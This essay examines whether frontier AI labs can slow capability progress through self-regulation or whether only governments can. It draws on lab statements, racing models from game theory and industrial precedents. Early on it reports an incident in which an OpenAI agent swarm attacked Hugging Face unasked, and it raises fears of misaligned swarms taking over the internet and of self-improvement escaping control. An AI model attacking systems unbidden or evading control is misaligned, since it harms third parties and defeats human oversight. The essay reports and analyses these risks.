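# Can AI research be slowed only by governments? Governance inside AI labs and the limits of self-regulation

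## What slowing AI would mean, and who could do it

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the few, and they compete with one another. On 30 November 2026, within hours of each other, the heads of two of these labs published calls for limits on their own work (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, co-founders of OpenAI, proposed shared limits on how far AI should surpass people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

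Either company could slow its own work without waiting for others, and both say they have done some of that. Yet Amodei wants legislation, and OpenAI wants standards that also bind its competitors, because it has been making safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Their requests raise the question of whether self-regulation can slow the growth of AI capability or whether only governments can. Self-regulation means rules that a company or industry sets and enforces on itself without legal compulsion. Most accounts of restraint inside the labs come from the labs themselves, which have reasons to look careful. Anthropic, for example, had sold its shares to the public eleven days before Amodei's essay appeared.

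### Why slow down, and why not

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) set out Amodei's case for "pacing", which means deliberately slowing capability progress (the growth in what the best AI models can do), without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Two developments had persuaded him. The first was that AI models were doing more and more of the work of building their successors. He thought that recursive self-improvement, in which AI does all of this work without human involvement, could outpace anyone's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) attacked the software platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the entire internet.

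Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or attack anything, and researchers would have had little to study. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He thinks that if researchers had another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment (making a model's aims match what its developers intend), they could greatly reduce the risk. By the same reasoning, a delay would be worth little if labs did not use it for such research.

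Opponents of slowing AI first point to competition. TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* quotes President Trump dismissing Amodei's concerns with the remark that "whoever wins with AI wins". Amodei partly agrees. He calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits in medicine and elsewhere are large, and that companies can build it safely. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, objected on X for a different reason. He called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, a set of rules that large companies can afford and startups cannot.

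Others think slowing AI doesn't go far enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi points out that the worry about authoritarian states seems to apply only to a pause that excludes them, and asks Amodei whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. The request is fair, because many of the arguments against slowing are about slowing alone and weaken as rivals slow too. The objection that slowing would delay new medicines still applies even if everyone slows.

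### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on the strength of the connections between its parts. Engineers call those strengths weights, and training uses data and computing power to adjust them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A lab that buys fewer chips, or cannot get them, must start its next model later or make it smaller.

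In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model learns to predict a very large body of data. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and it produces a base model with broad knowledge that later training refines. Postponing pretraining therefore delays every model that would be built on that base. Anthropic says it has postponed the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

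Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The lab gives the model tasks, often mathematics or coding problems with answers that a computer can check, and rewards it for completing them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from giving models more computing power while they work on an answer, and less from size alone. So a lab that delays pretraining can still keep improving its existing models. It can also pause RL. In August, OpenAI said it had stopped RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while smaller-scale training continued, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

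Developers typically alternate training with testing until a model meets their specifications, and they can require it to pass a test before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI requires a safety review before employees can use a research model and another before outsiders can, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues for an earlier check, saying that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run.

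Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, including building the next model. Recursive self-improvement would occur at this step, about which outsiders know especially little. The Straits Times reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A lab can delay internal deployment by keeping a finished model from its own researchers. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable, with an exemption for safety and security work.

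Release is the only step most customers see. A lab that sells access to a model on its own computers can withdraw that access later. If it instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall them, so any decision to delay or restrict the model has to come before publication. OpenAI says it held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

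A lab can pretrain one model while it applies RL to another and sells a third, so halting one of these steps doesn't stop the others. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, the same month the postponed pretraining run had been due to start. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, emphasizes this and adds that nobody outside Anthropic ever saw the original November date.

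### Four things that people call slowing

A claim that a lab has slowed down can mean any of four things. The lab may have released a model to customers later than it could have, delayed a training run, or moved people or computing power from making models more capable to making them safer. It may also have delayed the date at which anyone, anywhere, reaches a given capability. This last meaning matters most for the arguments about risk.

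A lab can delay a model's release without delaying the arrival of its capabilities. Suppose a lab finishes a model in March that can carry out a month-long software project unaided, but keeps it from customers until September because it fears misuse. From March on, the lab's engineers can use the model to help build its successor. They may also have more computing power for that work, since no customers are using the model, so the successor could arrive sooner than if the lab had released the model at once.

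Suppose instead that lab A postpones the training run by six months. It now reaches the capability in September, but lab B gets there in May, so the capability arrives only two months later than it would have. Call the delay *d* and the lead *L*, where the lead is how much sooner one lab would reach a given capability than the next. The capability's arrival is then delayed by min(*d*, *L*), the smaller of the two, provided that lab B carries on as before.

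Lab B might not carry on as before, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Other developers can't distill a model that its maker withholds. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that distillation requires an existing stronger model and cannot directly advance the best capability yet reached. A late release may therefore slow followers more than labs at the frontier.

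Release dates are weak evidence of how fast a lab's research is moving. Amodei has written that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and likely gave up much of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches. If so, its caution set it back against competitors, but that doesn't mean the capability was developed later, because Anthropic already had the model in February. The Washington Post observed that leading labs kept releasing advanced models after publicly calling for a slowdown, as reported in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. That is hard to reconcile with their calls, but a lab can release in October a model it finished in June, so the releases don't show whether research slowed.

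Shifts of effort are even harder to interpret. Brockman said that OpenAI paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Production engineering is not capability research, so the figure doesn't measure how much research slowed. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, with more than 100 to follow, some of them leaders of capability work. This bears more directly on capability research, but it is again the company's own account.

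### Who could apply a brake

Quite a few parties could delay at least one of these steps.

- Executives decide when a training run starts and when a model goes on sale.
- Boards can overrule executives. At OpenAI, a Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees decisions about whether safeguards suffice.
- Investors can punish caution or pay for it. The analyst Carolina Milanesi told TheWrap that public investors in Anthropic are buying safety credibility, while Anthropic's own prospectus warned them that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors.
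- Staff can refuse work, resign or speak out. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September with a public warning, lawmakers from both parties responded, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).
- Rival firms can act together. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-wide body to test models before release, and Elon Musk has suggested that competitors review one another's models, as Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, recounts.
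- Suppliers of chips and data centres can refuse or ration computing power, which pretraining needs in enormous quantities.
- Courts can make a company pay for harm that its carelessness causes. Amodei wants to keep that liability alongside new regulation. Thezvi agrees, and doubts that liability could do the job alone.
- Legislatures and regulators can forbid a training run, an internal use, a release or a whole class of system.
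- States can act together by treaty. OpenAI has said that it wants an international body able to slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

Executives, boards and staff mostly act on one company at a time, and that company's lead over its rivals limits how much they can delay the arrival of advanced AI. Courts can act on every company in their jurisdiction, but usually only after harm has occurred. Only rival firms acting together, suppliers, legislatures, regulators and states have a chance of slowing several labs at once.

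### Three claims to test

To say that only governments can slow AI is to make more than one claim, and evidence for one of them often does duty for another. Taken apart, they are:

1. One lab cannot slow the field alone.
2. Labs together cannot slow it without the state.
3. Governments can slow it, and will.

The claim about a single lab is too strong if read strictly, because a leader that postpones training can delay the arrival of more capable AI by up to the length of its lead. It might cause a longer delay if other labs copied its caution. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". In his account, Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them to join, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. He concedes that staying ahead, which gives Anthropic this influence, also accelerates the field. It is still unclear how long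 leads are and how rivals behave when the leader holds back.

To act jointly, the labs must find out what the others are doing and resist the temptation to defect. There may also be legal obstacles. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Still, without any law requiring it, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed that month to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners with continuing, employee-like access to a lab. This is a smaller commitment than agreeing to slow down.

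Whether governments can slow AI is a separate question from whether they will. According to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, which forced the company to disable both. A government can evidently take a model out of use, but this is little evidence of whether it can delay training, at home or abroad. By the start of December, governments had shown little will to act. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Even if both claims about the labs are true, governments might still do nothing, and then nobody would be slowing AI in practice.

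## Why one company's restraint may not slow the field: models of racing

A lab considering holding back must guess what its rivals will do, and their best choice depends on what they expect the lab to do. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on one another, offers several models of this situation. Most give little reason for optimism about a company slowing down alone. They differ on whether companies could slow down together without a government forcing them to.

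### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly from 0 to *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The probability that this AI works as intended is the winner's *s*; otherwise it causes a disaster.

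A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The parameter *µ* measures how much ability counts compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is large, the gaps in ability between teams are usually too wide to close by taking more risks.

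Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time, and its expected payoff rises to 0.9 × 0.595, or about 0.54. The other team then has a reason to cut its safety too. Further cuts stop helping when both teams reach *s* = 0.5, where the added danger exactly offsets the slightly better chance of winning. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Each team's expected payoff is now only 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

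Suppose one of the two teams goes back to complete safety by itself. It then wins only one race in eight. The other team wins the remaining seven and causes a disaster in half of them, so the overall risk of disaster falls from 50% to about 44%. The careful team gives up half of its expected payoff to achieve that reduction.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three states of knowledge. If no team knows any capability, each chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. If each knows only its own, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams gamble most. If everyone knows everything, the strongest team needs only to stay ahead of the runner-up, and it chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is the gap in capability between them. These formulas give the following risks of disaster:

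| Case | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity halved (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Ability counts for more (*µ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for a lot. Extra teams then make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that gamble. More surprisingly, information raises the risk, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front, while a leader that knows nothing has no such reason to cut them. But the teams in this model choose once and cannot react to one another, and whether openness is dangerous depends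 heavily on that assumption.

### How far one lab's delay carries

When labs speak of restraint today, they often mean delay. As long as rivals keep their speed, the simpler formula min(*d*, *L*) then gives how late the capability arrives, where *d* is the leading lab's delay and *L* is its lead. If the delay is six weeks, about as long as Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run, and the lead is two weeks, the capability arrives two weeks late and the former leader reaches it four weeks after its rival. If the lead is three months, the capability arrives six weeks late and the leader is still seven weeks ahead. If a lab that isn't leading waits, the capability arrives on the same day as before, because the leader hasn't slowed down.

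Rivals may speed up or slow down. If the nearest rival's arrival date changes by *m* weeks (positive if it slows down, negative if it speeds up), the capability's arrival date changes by min(*d*, *L* + *m*) weeks. The table gives this change for a six-week delay.

| Lab that delays | Rivals keep their speed | Rivals also delay six weeks | Rivals gain three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads by two weeks | 2 weeks later | 6 weeks later | 1 week sooner |
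| Leads by three months | 6 weeks later | 6 weeks later | 6 weeks later |
| Does not lead | No change | 6 weeks later | 3 weeks sooner |

A lab with a small lead can do harm by pausing if the pause tempts its rivals to speed up. Other labs must also join the pause widely for it to slow the field much. If the second-place lab joins but a third lab, five weeks behind the leader, does not, the capability arrives only five weeks late. The lab that keeps going during an American pause might well be Chinese.

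Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how rivals would respond to one lab's restraint. In the model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Each lab therefore keeps the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only a third of the danger it adds.

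This makes a racing lab very reluctant to wait. By Gan's formula, it accepts another month of delay only if that month cuts the cumulative hazard (the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over time) by at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*. Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, *κ* is the strength of a head start, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With Gan's numbers, this threshold is 8.3%. If a common rule bound every lab to the same research share, no lab could gain a head start on the others, and a cut of 0.25% would justify the month.

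In this calibration, the three racing labs each spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab almost stops this research, the other two cut their share only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If a common rule held all three to the same very low share, the risk would be 6%. One lab's restraint therefore achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the rule would. Its rivals slow a little because each is now more likely to win anyway and gains less from a head start. With a smaller prize, they could speed up instead. For three labs in nearly equal positions, the switch from speeding up to slowing down comes when the prize is three times what a surviving lab keeps whether it wins or not.

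A pause may also delay the lab that pauses by less time than the pause lasts. In Gan's model, a lab's computing power doubles every six months whether or not the lab is doing capability research, so it comes back from a pause better equipped. Halving the research share lengthens the modelled period of rapid progress from 18 months to only 22. By the same equations, a six-week pause at the start would delay the end of that period by a little over two weeks. This result depends on new chips continuing to arrive, and a lab that also cancelled its chip orders would lose more time.

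Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose to spend 50%. The 27% is therefore an illustration, not an estimate. Gan's labs also fix their research shares for the whole period, so they can't reward a rival for holding back or punish it for racing. I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

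Racing may give less of an advantage than racers think. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival countries. In the model, the advantage of racing shrinks as the technology becomes less predictable. If the two countries are level and only one races, that country's chance of winning is 82% when the model's uncertainty parameter is 0.1, but 54% when the parameter is 1.

### Dilemma or assurance

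Much of the pessimism about restraint comes from treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In an assurance game, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. The two-team race above can be either. It depends on how large a cut in safety the teams are considering, as one team's expected payoffs show:

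| Outcome | The cut is to *s* = 0.9 | The cut is to *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep complete safety | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This team alone cuts | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Both cut | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| This team alone keeps complete safety | 0.41 | 0.13 |

A small cut in safety benefits a team whether or not its rival makes one, so the middle column is a prisoner's dilemma. If a rule or an inspector could prevent small cuts, the teams would be left with an assurance game, because a large cut benefits a team only when its rival is cutting too. Each team would then keep complete safety if it thought the other was more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

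*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make such cooperation more likely: greater trust, a larger gain if everyone cooperates, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from cheating, and a worse result if everyone cheats. The paper notes that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves an assurance game, but some milder changes solve only the assurance game. Repeated interaction also helps, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. Close competition makes cooperation less likely, because a small gain from cheating may be enough to take the lead.

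All three authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote this paper. They acknowledge leaving out that cooperation comes in degrees, that a company may cut safety without realising it, and that rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept its word. They also assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they concede may be false for AI.

Whether labs face a dilemma or an assurance game may depend on how dangerous they think the race is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the maximum development speed. Once the most capable AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can occur that permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. Fudenberg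 and Koh express the danger of racing as a single number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs.

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the growth that firms would forgo by pacing is worth more to them than the safety, and they race.
- Between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria. This is the assurance game.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, a leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never does, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

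With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work an example at 0.9, in which a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. The value of this step depends entirely on what the rival does next. If the rival slows down too, both stay safe for good. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its payoff is 0.3396 instead of the 0.3448 it would have received by racing from the start. The loss is only 1.5%, but a firm that expects its rival to keep racing will not slow down.

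Both cutoffs fall as *g* rises, so faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, besides being useful in itself. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If firms see each other's models only after a lag, a firm that secretly breaks an agreement to pace can race at full speed until the lag ends, gaining a lead equal to the lag times 1 − *g*. At *g* = 0.5, a four-month lag gives it a lead worth two months of full-speed work. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to shorten the lag.

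The two models differ in what firms can do with information, which explains why this result seems to contradict the earlier finding that information makes a race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, and they can use what they learn only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a rival's move, so cheating is less attractive if others will soon notice. This seems to me closer to reality, because labs release AI models repeatedly and watch each other closely, at least while no single release decides the whole contest. But it requires both firms to agree on how large the danger is, since a lab that thinks disaster is unlikely will race even if its rival is frightened enough to go slowly.

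### When a rule helps and when it harms

Companies' failure to restrain themselves doesn't necessarily justify forcing them to. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulated a population of 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns most. Safe developers pay for precautions. Unsafe ones work *v* times as fast, but with probability *q* a setback wipes out everything they have earned.

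Suppose first that the race is short and the final prize is much larger than any income along the way. If all developers are unsafe, prizes come *v* times as fast, but developers lose a fraction *q* of them. They would therefore do better if all were safe when *q* is above 1 − 1/*v*. But an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one, so safe behaviour spreads by itself only when *q* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*).

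If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers are careful voluntarily. Between the two, they are careless even though they would all gain from being careful, so regulation helps. Below 33%, they would gain from being careless, so a rule requiring care would leave them worse off. As more teams enter, the middle range widens and the top range disappears.

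In a long race, developers depend mostly on what they earn along the way, and safe behaviour can spread even where, by Han and colleagues' measure, taking more risks would leave everyone better off. In those cases, tighter monitoring would make the outcome worse.

These findings are a good reason not to regulate automatically, but they don't carry over easily to catastrophic risks. Han and colleagues measure welfare by developers' earnings. In an extension, they spread the setback across everyone in the race, and the thresholds for a short race still hold. The calculation still leaves out losses to people outside the race. If a failed AI could harm millions of them, regulation would be worthwhile at a *q* much lower than 33%.

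Nobody has fitted any of these models to the conduct of real labs. Han and colleagues turned to modelling because the data did not exist, and modellers still choose the values for enmity, the size of the prize and the chance of disaster. The companies in the models are also much simpler than real ones, with no staff who can resign or boards that can overrule anyone. Askell and colleagues treat companies as if they cared only about profit, but say they don't believe this and use it as a worst case.

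Gan's model simplifies governments even more, assuming that a common rule binds every lab and costs nothing to enforce. This shows why labs might need a common rule, but it is no evidence that a state would write a good one or that an industry body could not. Gan also describes a way to reach the coordinated pace without a rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and publishing would also help foreign rivals.

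### Racing to the top

The models do not show how often one lab's restraint leads others to copy it. Amodei believes that good practice spreads through something like a market. He says that recruits tell other companies why they chose Anthropic, and that customers and the media sometimes exert the same pressure. He thinks people underestimate these pressures because nobody organises them. By "Race to the Top" he means showing that careful practices are workable and letting competition push other companies to adopt them, not hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind.

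If he is right, *m* in the formula above is positive, and a leader's delay can slow the field by more than the length of its lead. But his evidence is his own recollection of hiring, and he names neither the practices nor the companies that adopted them. We also cannot infer from a rival's interest in a practice how much it would sacrifice to adopt it. A lab might well publish a risk report to attract a few good engineers, but it would be less likely to postpone a training run by six weeks for them, because it could lose its place in the race.

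Thezvi likes the mechanism but suspects that it can mislead other companies about what attracts people, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is proud of. His larger objection is that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to raise other companies' standards from the front, and that makes its rivals race too. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think spreading them justifies the added racing.

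Amodei concedes that competing at the front speeds up the field, and that a company can set an example without leading, though a less powerful one. The two sides disagree about how much extra influence first place brings and how much acceleration it causes, and neither has measured these. Suppose Anthropic's presence at the front has brought a dangerous capability forward by three months, and its example then persuades every rival to join a six-week pause. The capability would still arrive about seven weeks sooner than if Anthropic had stayed behind the leaders. With a six-month pause, it would arrive three months later.

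## What self-regulation achieved in other industries and sciences

Game theory can show why competitors might break a promise to hold back, but not how often they do. Chemical companies, nuclear utilities and biologists have all set rules for themselves after an accident or a scare. The companies promised to work more safely, while the biologists promised to stop work for a time, which is closer to what AI labs would be promising if they agreed to slow their research.

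### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The US industry's trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada. Every member had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

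The codes let each company decide how much to achieve. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could use less paper in its offices and so meet the requirement to keep reducing waste. Companies assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

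King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the Toxic Release Inventory, to which US factories must report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but these were large firms that owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. The weight was the inverse of the smallest spill that a company must report to the government. This threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure. A firm's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size.

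Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simplest comparison they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they hesitate to say that membership did harm, but they are more confident that it did not help. The companies that joined also tended to be dirtier than others in their branch, perhaps because they needed the programme's good reputation more.

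After 1990, companies outside Responsible Care started improving faster, while members carried on at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing public attention to the companies that hadn't joined. The programme would have looked like a success if no one had compared the two groups. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and members could have pointed to their own share of the fall.

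Later research found worse results for pollution and better results for accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and corrected for firms' reasons for joining. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Yet Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different statistical method gave a reduction less than a quarter as large.

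These results may be compatible. An explosion can destroy the owner's plant and becomes widely known, whereas the harm from ordinary emissions falls mostly on other people. Companies that exchanged advice through Responsible Care had their own reasons to use what they learned about accidents, but they had fewer reasons to spend money on reducing emissions, and the association did not force them to.

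From 2005 the programme required every member to be certified by an independent third party. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compares 1,460 facilities before and after the change and finds no significant effect on accidents. Outside checks evidently do not guarantee better conduct, although certification may have reduced pollution, which the study did not measure.

### Nuclear power: peer inspection and a regulator

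In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nine months later the utilities that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. A serious accident at one plant could ruin the owners of all the others, a position that Rees's standard history describes in its title, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The utilities also wanted to avoid stricter rules from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to StoneTurn's summary of Rees's work in a report on safety at nuclear sites.

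The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for the oil industry. Its 2011 report said that a team of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on long loan from the industry, and the rest came from other utilities just for that inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data and two more on site before writing its report. INPO paid industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected, which government agencies often struggle to do.

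The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each nuclear site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. The industry's mutual insurer charged lower premiums for plants with good grades and expected utilities to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight. Chemical executives also pressured lagging companies at meetings, but they had no independent grades to use and no insurer to reinforce the pressure.

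In its hardest case, INPO still needed the government to act. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including staff asleep at work. More inspections, meetings and letters failed to fix them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut on 31 March 1987, more than two years after INPO's first reports, according to the Commission's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, 33 control-room operators had slept on the job or neglected their duties.

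INPO's warnings had prompted the order, and its criticism of the company's reopening plan contributed to several executives losing their jobs. Neither organisation achieved this alone. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in other cases INPO persuaded companies to shut plants or delay opening them. But those companies also knew that the NRC could force them to do so.

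James Ellis, then INPO's president, gave the oil spill commission figures in 2010 showing large improvements at US reactors. In the 1980s a typical reactor produced 63% of its maximum annual output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010 it produced 91% and had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen by a factor of six. These figures don't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every nuclear utility was a member, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC was also inspecting the plants. Ellis wrote in a presentation that self-regulation was "not perfect and not sufficient".

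The public also has to take much of INPO's work on trust. StoneTurn recounts that the industry rejected only one recommendation from a review it commissioned in 1985, which was to name the best and worst plants. INPO argued that plant staff would speak less freely if it published its assessments, and it fought the consumer advocate Ralph Nader in court for nine years to keep them private. The NRC can read them, however. Its current chair, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. At its best, this arrangement combines INPO's detailed knowledge of the plants with the NRC's power to shut them down.

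The oil spill commission also described failures that followed when the government let industries regulate themselves. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged the housing market, the SEC's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it. Electric utilities had a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and federal regulators held off on imposing rules. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

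### Scientists who stopped their own research

When INPO persuaded a utility to shut a nuclear plant, the plant was meant to reopen once specific safety problems were solved. Safer plants broke down less often, so utilities had more power to sell. A pause in research offers no such reward, so research pauses in biology are a harder and more relevant test of self-regulation.

In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg was developing recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that genes from a tumour virus might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed further experiments in his own laboratory, but other researchers carried on. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*.

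In July 1974 he and a group of prominent scientists published a letter in *Science* asking everyone to pause the research until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted about seven months, until some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict rules.

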